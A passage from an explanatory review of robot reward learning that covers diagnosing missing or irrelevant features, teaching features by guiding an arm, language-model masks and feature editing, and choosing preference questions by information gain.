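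The researchers prove that a robot can use this fact if it chooses the weights that make the person's orders most probable and the limit on the weights' size is very high. Such a robot follows a person's first order exactly when some set of weights makes that order the best action. Multiplying those weights by a large enough number raises the order's probability above one half. The weights the robot chooses must make the order at least that probable, so they also rank it first.

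The test works as follows:

1. For an initial period, the robot obeys every order.
2. It takes each of these orders separately, estimates the weights from that order alone, and checks whether it would have chosen the same action.
3. If it would have disobeyed more than a small share of them, it concludes that it probably lacks a feature and goes on obeying. Otherwise, it starts acting on weights estimated from all the orders.

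Milli and colleagues simulated this with ten possible actions at each step and an initial period of ten orders. The robot with the test earned more reward than one without it when features were missing, and did just as well when none were. The simulated person was noisily rational, as the robot assumed, and each choice was independent of the last. The result may therefore not carry over directly to a person guiding a robot arm.

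### Missing, or learned badly

A robot may have the right feature and still fail to recognise it. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) considers a robot that learned its features with the laptop in one place. When someone moves the laptop, the learned penalty stays at the old position. The person pushes the arm away from the laptop, but no feature explains the push, so β̂ is low. A robot that always takes a low β̂ to mean that a feature is missing would learn a second laptop feature, then a third after the next move, and the extra features could lead to more spurious correlations.

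Their method tests whether an existing feature would have explained the push if the laptop had not moved. The robot calculates how far the laptop moved and shifts both its planned path and the corrected one back by the same amount, so that they pass the laptop's old position as the original paths pass its new one. It then estimates β again for each feature separately. If a feature now explains the push, the robot concludes that the feature belongs to the laptop and moves it to the laptop's new position. If no feature does, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

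In a simulated example, the robot had learned one feature around a laptop and another around a vase. Near the laptop's new position, both features were zero on both the planned and corrected paths, so neither could explain the correction. After the shift, the laptop feature fell from 20.13 on the planned path to 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature remained zero. The robot matched the laptop feature to the moved laptop.

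The method assumes that people correct one feature at a time. Its basic form also assumes that the robot knows which object moved. An engineer has to choose how high the new β must be. Lourenço and colleagues illustrate the method with only one simulated arm, and they leave for later work the case where a robot learned a feature wrongly because it had too little data. Later sections cover two other faults that need different treatment. People may demonstrate a feature too inconsistently, which Merker and colleagues study, and a robot may meet terrain that was never in its training.

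Pushing the robot may not be enough to show which object matters. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes another method, in which a person keeps the robot's movement fixed and rearranges the objects until the movement is acceptable. Only the object they moved can then explain why the movement became acceptable. The researchers tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a cup beside it that it could ignore. From robot movements alone, all of their models learned a penalty around the starting positions of both objects, and none learned that only the laptop mattered.

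When the laptop moved in the examples instead, a model given hand-built measurements of each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned roughly the right feature. Two models that had to learn these relative positions penalised too wide an area. Ngui and colleagues generated the examples themselves and have not yet tested whether people would find it natural to correct the scene rather than the robot.

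### Careless people or missing information

A low β shows that the robot's weights and its model of the person together fit the behaviour poorly, but not which of the two is wrong. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from an incorrect noisy-rational model. There may be no general way to do so from behaviour alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that it is generally impossible to infer both a person's reward and how they turn it into actions.

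One approach is to assume that the people are competent and ask how much information would have to be missing to explain their choices. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) apply it to medical treatment records in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but nobody recorded the blood pressure. An ordinary estimator infers that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes, but the data are equally consistent with doctors who always chose correctly.

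The method first estimates one reward for all the records and holds it fixed. It then looks for the smallest adjustments to that reward, chosen separately for each patient or trajectory, that would make the recorded actions look close to optimal. The total size of the adjustments measures how much information is missing. Each adjustment applies to a region of the recorded data, so it also indicates where the information is missing.

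In simulated navigation, a hidden variable determined whether the demonstrator turned left or right. At the turning point, the ordinary estimator predicted 67.9% of actions correctly, and the adjusted reward predicted 99.6%. The average size of the adjustments was 1.2 with one turn, 1.1 when one hidden variable controlled two turns, and 2.7 when two independent variables controlled them. The average size therefore increased with the amount of hidden information rather than the number of turns.

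The researchers also used records of how intensive-care doctors treated low blood pressure. When time was the only feature, the average size was 13.66. Adding measurements that predicted little about the treatment barely changed it, to 13.56, whereas using all the measurements reduced it to 5.63.

The remaining 5.63 could come from things the doctors saw at the bedside. It could also come from inconsistent decisions, because the method assumes the doctors were nearly always right. The method would also miss a substitute feature. In the training scene with the second person, the laptop weight already predicts the detour, so the robot would need hardly any adjustment.

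### Why more features can hide the gap

Milli and colleagues recommend giving the robot more features as a precaution. In their simulations, a robot with irrelevant extra features still did better than one that always obeyed, while a robot with too few features could do worse than the obedient one.

However, every extra feature gives the robot another way to explain behaviour it has misunderstood. In the first-order test with two features, many of the ten actions lie in the middle of the others, where no weights can make them best. With nine features, barring coincidences, each action is best under some set of weights. A robot with nine of the person's ten features would therefore pass the test every time, even though it lacks the tenth.

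*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that, with the right reward, the maximum-entropy model can fit any behaviour in which every action has some probability. If the robot can represent all such rewards, it can explain even careless or random behaviour as the pursuit of some goal, so it can't use a poor fit to detect a missing feature.

Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit on what one demonstration can reveal, and they propose collecting more varied ones. A wrong set of weights may explain any single demonstration, but it is less likely to explain all of them. A second demonstration closes the coffee robot's loophole. Suppose someone blocks path C, and the first person takes A, which has a cost of 2.8 for them, rather than B, which has a cost of 2.9. The weights that ignore length explained C, but at β = 10 they give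 A a probability below 0.001. The weights that ignore the laptop explain A but not C. When the two demonstrations are combined, the lowest β in the table fits best under all four sets of weights without the person feature. With all three features and the true weights, β = 10 still fits best.

To choose that second scene deliberately, the robot would have to suspect that the person is protecting something other than the laptop. Methods that select informative scenes or questions usually try to distinguish between rewards the robot can already represent. Recent work by Merker and colleagues does this too, starting from a given list of candidate features. Bobu and colleagues leave open how a robot should ask for demonstrations that would reveal a feature missing from its list.

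## Adding a missing feature and leaving out irrelevant ones

When no weights on its existing features explain what a person does, the robot needs a new feature. An engineer can write one by hand. Person exposure, for example, takes only a few lines of code, which other engineers can read and check. But Bobu and colleagues point out that a complex feature can take a lot of trial and error to write, and the engineer is unlikely to be present when someone pushes the arm away from their chest.

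Another option, deep inverse reinforcement learning, replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network that learns the reward from the robot's raw state, meaning the positions and angles that its software records. Nobody has to work out in advance what matters. But a network can represent so many different rewards that a lot of them fit a few demonstrations. After one demonstration of a path around the laptop, for example, the network may have learned that the person likes curved paths.

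A person can also teach the missing feature separately by moving the arm, or describe it in words and have a language model write the code for it. Either way, the reward can remain a weighted sum, so the robot has only one more weight to estimate. Moving the arm can convey things that are hard to put into words, such as how much more room a person wants in front of them than at their side. Describing the feature takes less effort, but the language model's code may not match what the person meant.

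All of these repairs depend on what the robot records. If its data contain no information about the person's location, neither code nor a network can compute the distance to the person.

### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* describes how a person can teach a feature during a task. Suppose the coffee robot has weights of 1 for length and 2 for laptop exposure, lacks the person feature, and is following path B. The person pushes the arm away, and the robot's estimate of β is so low that it pauses and asks for help. The repair then has five steps:

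1. The person puts the robot's hand where the missing feature is strongest, such as right in front of their chest, and guides it away until they are comfortable with the distance. This recording is a feature trace. They give several, starting at different heights and moving in different directions.
2. The software pairs up the states in each trace. In every pair, the earlier state should have the higher feature value.
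3. A small neural network learns to give each state a value that agrees with these pairs.
4. The robot adds the network's output to its list of features, with a weight of zero.
5. The robot goes back to the original push, uses it to update the new weight, and plans again.

People are unreliable at assigning numbers to states, but they can easily move the arm from a worse state to a better one. A single trace of 31 states, the average length in Bobu and colleagues' later tests, also gives 465 ordered pairs to compare, so ten such traces give 4,650.

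If φ(s) is the network's value for state s, the network's probability that s has more of the feature than s′ is

P(s above s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′)).

This is the noisy-rational formula with two options, so training can tolerate an unsteady hand. If the network gives two states values of 0.6 and 0.4, the probability that the first ranks higher is 0.55. Training makes the recorded orders more probable, which widens the gap between the values.

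The order within each trace doesn't make values comparable between traces. The values could fall from 1 to 0.5 along one trace and from 0.5 to 0 along another, even though both began right in front of the person. The software also pairs the starting states of different traces, and their end states, and trains the network to give each of these pairs a probability of 0.5. Ten traces give only 90 such pairs, so the researchers repeated each one five times and made it count ten times as much in training. Someone who cannot start a trace where the feature is strongest can give a percentage instead.

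The robot sets the new feature's weight with the usual rule for learning from a push, but keeps the other weights fixed. Suppose the network reproduces person exposure exactly and the push turns path B into path C. Exposure falls by 0.6, so with a step size of 1 the person weight rises from 0 to 0.6. That is still below 0.833, the weight at which the robot switches from B to C. A second such push raises the weight to 1.2, and the robot takes C.

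### Tests on a real arm

Bobu and colleagues themselves first taught a seven-joint arm six features: height above the table, the tilt of the cup, closeness to a laptop, closeness to a laptop that had moved since training, closeness to a person, and being above or between two objects. They recorded 20 traces for each feature, except the moved laptop and the two objects, which got 40 each. They then compared the learned values with the true ones at 10,000 states across the arm's reach, many far from any trace.

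With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. For the two objects, the network learned the general shape but not the detail. Its input was 27 numbers giving the positions of all the robot's joints and the objects. When the researchers gave it only the nine numbers for the hand and the two objects, it learned the detail too.

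Teaching a feature separately doesn't stop a network from picking up accidental patterns in irrelevant inputs. The network learned poorly when given both positions and orientations, so for the main results the researchers gave it only the one each feature needed. An automatic method chose correctly between them in about 85% of experiments.

The researchers compared this approach with deep inverse reinforcement learning. In three tasks, each robot started with one relevant feature and one irrelevant one, but lacked a second relevant feature. The first robot learned the missing feature from up to ten traces and its weight from pushes. The second learned from up to ten full demonstrations, which contained about twice as many states, and its network also received the known features. The first robot's learned reward was closer to the true one (p < 0.0001), and the paths it planned for 100 pairs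 of start and goal positions had higher true reward (p = 0.0001). More demonstrations did not consistently reduce the second robot's error.

In a harder test, both robots started without any features, and the true reward depended on one, two or three of them. The first robot received up to 10 traces per feature and one to three demonstrations. The second learned from raw state and received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. The taught features again gave a more accurate reward overall. But when the reward depended only on height above the table, both robots' paths were equally good. The difference in the paths was significant only when the researchers left that task out (p = 0.0097).

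### What novices could teach

Bobu and colleagues also recruited 12 people with technical backgrounds who did not know the method. Because of the pandemic, the participants worked online and dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. After practising on one feature, they gave ten traces for each of three others. The features learned from their traces were much closer in quality to the experts' than to an untrained network's. Novices and experts did not differ significantly (p = 0.0964), but a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

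The next table shows how rewards built on taught features compared with rewards learned from raw state.

| Features people taught | Taught by experts | Taught by novices |
|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | More accurate | More accurate |
| Every feature | More accurate | No reliable difference |

When novices taught every feature, the errors in several features combined and the advantage disappeared. The raw-state method had the benefit of learning from experts' demonstrations on a physical arm, but the novices also had help from experts, who provided the pushes and demonstrations that set the weights. Several participants said they knew which traces to give but found it hard to give them with a mouse, so guiding a real arm might work better.

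The researchers had also told the participants what each feature was and shown them a picture of it. At home, people would have to teach a feature they had only in mind, which the study did not test. A feature such as comfort may be too abstract to teach this way. A robot also needs a way to reject a badly taught feature. Bobu and colleagues suggest checking whether the new feature explains the person's original input, or showing the person what the robot has learned.

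### How irrelevant features mislead a reward

Adding many features can cause the opposite fault. Suppose an apple lies beside the laptop in every demonstration, so each path has the same exposure to both, and the robot measures both. The person's weights are 2 for the laptop and 0 for the apple, but any two weights that add up to 2 predict the same choices. An estimator that penalizes large weights may return 1 and 1. If someone then removes the apple, path A has a cost of 2.0 and path C has a cost of 2.1, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop, with a regret of 0.6.

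Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this fault in rewards learned from comparisons. A simulated person chose the better of two trajectories according to a known true reward, and a neural network learned to predict the choices. The researchers then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one. In the first task, Reacher, a two-joint arm had to reach a target. In the others, a robot fed a person with a spoon or scratched an itch on the person's arm. Each network learned from 52,326 comparisons.

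| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the less successful robot, so the training had worked as intended and the fault was in the reward. In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Joint speed is not part of the true reward, but in the comparisons, slightly higher speeds tended to accompany higher reward. The network learned to reward speed slightly, and the robot exploited this by spinning much faster than in any trajectory the network had learned from. Testing the network on more trajectories of the original kind could not reveal this problem.

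Removing the irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved performance in Reacher. The more of them the researchers left in, the worse the robot did. Removing them did not help with feeding, because the main error there involved a relevant feature. Successful robots almost always approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the head. Besides well-chosen features, the network needed examples of a spoon that had gone too far.

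Removing irrelevant inputs and using more data did not solve the itch-scratching task. Performance improved sharply when the researchers added a hand-written feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched successfully. The network already had all the measurements needed to compute this feature but had not learned to combine them. Hand-written features can therefore be worth the effort even when the raw data are complete.

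A missing feature can also make a network rely on irrelevant ones. In another feeding test, the robot succeeded in 97.3% of attempts when the reward network had information about the food, and in 4.0% when it did not. Without that information, the network put more weight on a joint angle and on parts of the robot's action unrelated to the true reward. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

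These 2022 experiments used small networks and simulated people, so they show how the fault arises rather than how common it is now. In a running task whose true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, the problem largely disappeared with more comparisons.

### Using language to filter what the robot already measures

If a person says "stay away from the laptop", the apple is probably irrelevant. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to draw this kind of conclusion. In the paper, a robot arm hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person, and its state is described by 19 numbers. The language model, GPT-4o, receives the instruction and a description of the state, and marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). The list of marks is called a mask.

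A simple way to use the mask would be to set every irrelevant number to zero, but then one wrong mark would hide something important from the robot. The researchers instead add a penalty to maximum-entropy training:

λ × Σ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|.

Here mⱼ is the mark for number j, r is the reward, and the sum runs over the numbers and the demonstrated states. The software changes each number by a random amount between 0 and 1. The penalty grows when changing an irrelevant number changes the reward.

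Their reward is a neural network, but the effect is easier to see in a weighted sum. The average random change is 0.5, so the penalty for each irrelevant feature at each state is λ/2 times the absolute value of its weight. In the apple example, the demonstrations fit equally well however the robot divides a weight of 2 between the apple and the laptop. Penalizing only the apple weight leads the robot to choose 0 for the apple and 2 for the laptop. If the language model wrongly marked the person as irrelevant, the penalty would pull the person weight towards zero, but enough demonstrations could still keep it away from zero.

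In simulation, a person could want the mug close to or far from each of several things, or not care, which gave 242 possible preferences. The researchers measured how often each learned reward picked the better of two new trajectories. They compared their method with setting irrelevant numbers to zero and with an existing method that gives the network the instruction but no mask. The existing method needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations as theirs to do equally well. Setting irrelevant numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from the language model, especially as the number of demonstrations grew.

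People often give incomplete instructions, such as "stay away" without saying from what. When they do, a second language model, GPT-5, compares the demonstration with the shortest path and suggests what the person meant. On six simple preferences, its suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. The next table shows how this step affected the masks.

| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that the mask marked |
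|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 71% | 88% |

Clarifying an instruction removed many irrelevant numbers from the mask, but it also removed a few more of the relevant ones. For the coffee robot, leaving out the person is usually a worse mistake than keeping the apple, so the masks could improve overall even as the more dangerous kind of error becomes more common.

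Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. For new preferences, regret was 44.8% lower than with the existing method when the language model produced the masks, and 59.4% lower when the masks were perfect. To measure regret, Hwang and colleagues used each reward to choose from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. A planner that searches freely has more chances to find a path that scores well because of an error in the reward, as happened with the spinning arm.

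Language can also filter physical corrections. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a person's corrections with their spoken or written remarks. A language model estimates which existing features a remark concerns and how their weights should change. In simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, combining the two reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with using physical corrections alone.

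In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ask people comparing trajectories to give a reason as well as a choice. Suppose every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the robot to pick up the large red one. A network could learn to reward either size or redness. If the person adds "because it picks up the large box", the software turns the reason into a direction in the space where the network represents trajectories. It splits each trajectory's representation into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it, and trains the first part to explain the choice. When the researchers swapped the colours, rewards learned this way were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those from the other methods they tested. This directly addresses the fault that Tien and colleagues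 found, provided that people give their real reasons.

### Using language to propose what is missing

A mask can only select from features the robot already has, but a language model can also write a missing feature. Merker and colleagues mention language models as one possible source of the candidate features their robot starts with.

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) alternates between using a language model to identify a missing feature and using inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the weights from demonstrations. The method works only when the language model's assumptions match what the person wants. It also never removes a feature, even one added by mistake.

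*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a method that adds missing features and removes irrelevant ones. After a remark such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model checks whether the existing features cover it. If not, the model names a new feature and writes code to compute it. It may then broaden a feature, for example to cover all electronic devices. Finally, it reviews the features one at a time and removes those that no longer seem relevant. The robot estimates the weights of the remaining features from demonstrations.

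The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives in small grid worlds, each with a faulty list of features and one remark. In the table, 1 is the true reward of the best possible path and 0 is that of the worst.

| Method | Needs a new feature | Needs a broader feature | Needs a feature removed | Needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Only adds features (Peng and colleagues) | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
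| Starts with a long list and only removes | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Rewrites the whole list at once | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The last row uses the same language model as FLEX, so much of the improvement comes from dividing the work into separate steps. When the only fault was an irrelevant feature, the method that never removes features still scored 0.95, probably because it learned a small weight for that feature from the demonstrations. In the longer tests, which had a sequence of five remarks with new objects appearing between them, its performance fell as unnecessary features accumulated.

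Proposing a feature to add was the least reliable step. In 105 separate trials of each step, the language model made the wrong change 8.6% of the time when adding, 5.7% when broadening and 3.8% when removing. If these errors were independent, about one remark in six would lead to at least one wrong change. All the trials used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm after seeing its current path and the path it should take. They rated FLEX above the method that only adds features on task performance (p = 0.035), understanding what they meant (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended consequences (p = 0.047). Their ratings of FLEX and the method that only removes features differed significantly only on understanding (p = 0.031). The researchers later combined these corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real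 arm, and FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. They have not yet tested FLEX with people correcting a physical robot as it moves.

A language model is most useful for preferences that many people share. It can infer that someone who protects a laptop from coffee would also protect a phone, but it is likely to misjudge an unusual preference. Feature traces do not rely on expectations about what people usually want, so they may suit personal preferences better. The code FLEX writes relies on a description of each object's position and properties in the scene. FLEX can therefore propose a feature that was absent from the reward, but not one that depends on something the robot has never recorded.

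A reward can combine the right features badly. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward for a simulated walking robot. It chose the right features, which were forward speed, upright posture and body height, but the reward penalised walking faster than one metre per second even though the task allows it. Early in training, when the robot was barely moving, only the posture and height terms gave it any guidance, and they favoured standing still. FLEX estimates weights from demonstrations instead of taking them from the language model, so it does not use what a remark such as "stay even further away from the laptop" implies about the laptop weight.

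## Settling weights the demonstrations left open

A robot can measure everything the person cares about and still be unable to tell how much one feature counts. Suppose several demonstrations keep the cup well away from the person but pass the laptop at very different distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have been too busy keeping the cup upright to watch the distance. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues call a feature underspecified when the demonstrations do not settle its weight.

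Either guess can be wrong. If the person does not care about the laptop, their weights are 1, 0 and 2. Path A then costs 1.2 and path C costs 2.0, so a robot that makes the detour has a regret of 0.8. If they do care, their weights are the usual 1, 2 and 2, and a robot that goes over the laptop has a regret of 0.6.

### Indifferent or distracted

The noisy-rational model has a single β, so it assumes that a person controls every feature equally well. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own:

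P(ξ) ∝ exp(−Σ βᵢθᵢΦᵢ(ξ)).

A high βᵢ means the person controls feature i consistently. If βᵢ is zero, the feature has no effect on their demonstrations, however much they care about it.

Suppose β is 1 for length and person exposure. Someone with a laptop weight of 0 takes paths A, B and C with probabilities of 0.60, 0.13 and 0.27. Someone with a laptop β of 0 takes them with the same probabilities, whether their laptop weight is 2 or 20. The formula contains only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ, so a half-distracted person also looks just like an attentive person who cares half as much.

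More demonstrations of the same kind cannot separate the laptop's weight from the person's attention to it. New scenes resolved other ambiguities, but they cannot resolve this one if the person's attention stays the same, because the product of weight and attention is then the same in every scene. If the person pays less attention to the laptop than to other features, an estimator that assumes equal attention will give the laptop too little weight. To find out whether this has happened, the robot has to change what the person attends to.

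### Finding the doubtful feature

Merker and colleagues look for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. Suppose five demonstrations have laptop exposures of 0.1, 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, and person exposures of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The variance is the sum of the squared differences from the mean, divided by one less than the number of demonstrations. It is 0.085 for laptop exposure and 0.002 for person exposure.

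These numbers are hard to interpret on their own because some features naturally vary more than others. The researchers therefore simulate people who attend to different combinations of features, covering every possible combination. For each one, they generate 20 demonstrations, repeatedly draw ten of them and record the variances. This shows how much each feature typically varies when people control it and when they ignore it.

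The robot then calculates a probability for each set of features that the person may have neglected:

P(set | variances) ∝ P(set) × Π P(varianceᵢ | controlled or neglected).

Suppose the variance in distance to the laptop is eight times as probable if the demonstrator neglected that distance as if they controlled it, and the variance in distance to the person is ten times as probable if they controlled that distance as if they neglected it. With equal priors, the demonstrator is eight times as likely to have neglected only the laptop as to have neglected neither feature, and ten times as likely to have neglected only the laptop as to have neglected both.

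The number of possible sets doubles with every added feature, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight. Irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, also vary widely. A language model, GPT-5.2, therefore first removes features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task. This avoids pointless questions, but it could also remove a feature that matters only to this person. The formula treats the variances as independent, although features are often correlated. For example, a detour around the laptop is usually longer.

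### Asking for demonstrations of one feature

If the laptop is the doubtful feature, the robot says that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. It then estimates one set of weights from all the demonstrations, but with different values of β:

| Demonstrations | β for the laptop | β for the other features |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Low | High |
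| New, focused on the laptop | High | Low |

Someone concentrating on the laptop may let the cup pass at varying distances from their own body. If the robot used the same values of β for both sets of demonstrations, it could take this as evidence that the person cares less about their own safety. With the low β, the estimator learns little about the other features from the new demonstrations.

In this arrangement, the balance between the laptop and the other features depends on the two high values being equally accurate. The demonstrations cannot be used to check this, because only the product of β and the weight affects behaviour. The robot's laptop weight would still be too low if people controlled the laptop distance less closely than it assumes. Merker and colleagues chose the high and low values using simulated people.

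The researchers tested the method on a simulated arm with the four features described earlier. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two features, then up to five more. The researchers calculated the normalised reward by averaging the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest, then dividing by the range of true rewards in the test set.

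With one neglected feature, the method did better than asking about random features in all four cases, and came close to a version that was told which feature the person had neglected. With two neglected features, the advantage varied. There was less to gain when the neglected feature was height, because trajectories that did well on the other three features often stayed close to the table anyway. The method also matched or beat random questions after the researchers added four irrelevant objects.

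### What changed with real people

Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm carrying a mug. Before each set of three demonstrations, the robot named the feature whose weight was uncertain, showed the path it would currently take, or only asked for demonstrations. Every participant tried all three versions. The uncertain feature was distance to the person in one task and distance to the laptop in the other.

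| What the robot did before asking | Average change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| Named the feature | +0.021 |
| Showed its current path | −0.016 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |

Naming the feature did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), but the changes were small. An increase of 0.021 is about 2% of the difference between the best and worst test trajectories. The robot always named the correct feature, so the study did not test whether it could diagnose real people's demonstrations.

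Much of the difference came from how the robot used the demonstrations. It used separate values of β only after naming a feature, because otherwise it could not assume what people had attended to. Without separate values, the result after an explanation fell from +0.021 to −0.017. When all three versions used separate values, the differences between them were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). The study therefore supports combining the explanation with separate values, but it does not establish that the explanation made the demonstrations themselves more useful.

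Explanations did change how people gave demonstrations. Most participants reported emphasising the feature the robot named, whereas those who had watched the robot's path often misjudged which feature was at fault. When the robot named the distance to the person, the spread in participants' average laptop distances was 3.4 times as wide as without guidance, which suggests that they controlled the laptop distance less tightly.

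Their distances from the named object also varied. Merker and colleagues think the phrase "distance to the laptop" was ambiguous. Some people showed a safe working distance, while others kept the mug as far away as they could. A robot that combined both kinds of demonstration would learn a compromise that neither group wanted.

Explanations did not significantly reduce the workload. Five participants preferred them, five preferred watching the robot's path, and two preferred no guidance. Some who preferred watching the path found it easier to make a small change to a movement they could see.

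### Choosing between two paths

Giving new demonstrations means more work for someone who has already struggled to control everything at once. The robot can instead show two trajectories and ask which one the person prefers. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) developed this approach in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* for movements that are hard to demonstrate, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre. Their robot generates the trajectories itself.

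With two options, the noisy-rational model becomes

P(prefers ξ₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(C(ξ₂) − C(ξ₁)))).

Suppose the length and person weights are known, and the robot assigns equal probability to laptop weights of 0 and 2. With β = 5, the possible questions compare as follows.

| Question | Chance of choosing the first path if the laptop weight is 0 | The same if it is 2 | Volume removed | Information gained (bits) |
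|---|---|---|---|---|
| C or A? | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| A or B? | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| C or B? | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0 |
| A or an identical path? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Comparing C with B reveals nothing about the laptop weight because both paths have the same laptop exposure.

Sadigh and colleagues choose the question expected to remove the most volume from the hypothesis space, meaning the largest share of the robot's belief about the weights. If p is the predicted probability of one of the two answers, the expected share is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², which is highest when the robot considers both answers equally likely. In simulated driving, their method learned faster than methods that did not actively choose their questions or did not generate their own trajectories.

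However, the robot also assigns equal probability to both answers when the two paths are the same. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that showing a path twice gets the highest possible score, although the answer gives the robot no information. They explain that volume removal works in practice because the search usually stops at some other question. Even so, the method often produces pairs of paths that people can barely tell apart.

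They choose the question with the highest information gain instead:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights).

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain result. The first term is high when the robot cannot predict the answer. The second is low when the person would answer confidently whatever their weights are. For the choice between C and A, the gain is 1.00 − 0.20 = 0.80 bits. For two identical paths, it is 1 − 1 = 0.

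Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods with 15 people in simulated tasks and 12 people using a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which was which. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every task (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the final trajectory learned from those questions (p < 0.05).

The robot can also let people answer "about equal". This requires a parameter δ, the smallest difference people notice. Suppose δ and β are both 1 and the true weights are 1, 2 and 2, so that C's cost is 0.6 lower than A's. The model predicts that people will choose C 40% of the time, A 17% of the time and "about equal" 43% of the time. In simulations, the "about equal" option reduced the number of wrong answers.

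Questions take time to answer, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop asking when every question's total is negative. If the penalty is 0.3 bits, the coffee robot should ask about C and A but not about A and B.

### Resetting only the doubtful weights

A robot that has already seen demonstrations starts out favouring some weights over others. Suppose the demonstrations have left it 95% sure that the laptop weight is 0 rather than 2. With β = 1, each time the person chooses C over A, the odds in favour of 2 roughly double. It therefore takes five such answers in a row for 2 to become the more probable weight, compared with one if the robot had started from even odds.

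In their follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues correct this belief before the robot asks anything. They approximate it with a bell-shaped distribution over the weights, then edit the distribution one group of features at a time:

- For features that the demonstrations covered well, they keep the estimates and the remaining uncertainty.
- For underspecified features, they make all values equally probable within the limit on the length of the weight vector.
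- For irrelevant features, they centre the weight on zero, more tightly when a language model is more confident that the feature does not matter.

Most of the uncertainty now lies in the underspecified weights, so a robot that chooses questions by information gain will ask mainly about the corresponding features. It can also name a feature whose weight is uncertain and ask the person to focus on it when answering. It then interprets the answer with β set to zero for all the other features.

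The researchers tested the reset in two simulated scenes, with an arm carrying either a coffee cup or a sharp utensil. They compared it with ordinary comparison learning that started from the uncorrected belief. Across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, normalised reward with the reset averaged 13.0% higher after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the utensil scene. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, so much of the gain came from discarding the wrong beliefs about neglected features that the robot had learned from the demonstrations.

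If the robot wrongly infers that the person neglected a feature, the reset discards a good estimate, and the robot performs worse until the answers provide a new one.

The available trajectories also limit what the robot can ask. In another test, an arm carried a knife near a cat and a stove. When the demonstrations neglected the blade's direction, even random questions worked about as well as the new method, because blade direction varied widely across the recorded trajectories. Trajectories that stayed clear of both the cat and the stove were rarer. When the demonstrations neglected one of those distances, the ordinary method still brought the knife closer to the neglected hazard after ten questions.

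### When it helps to name the feature

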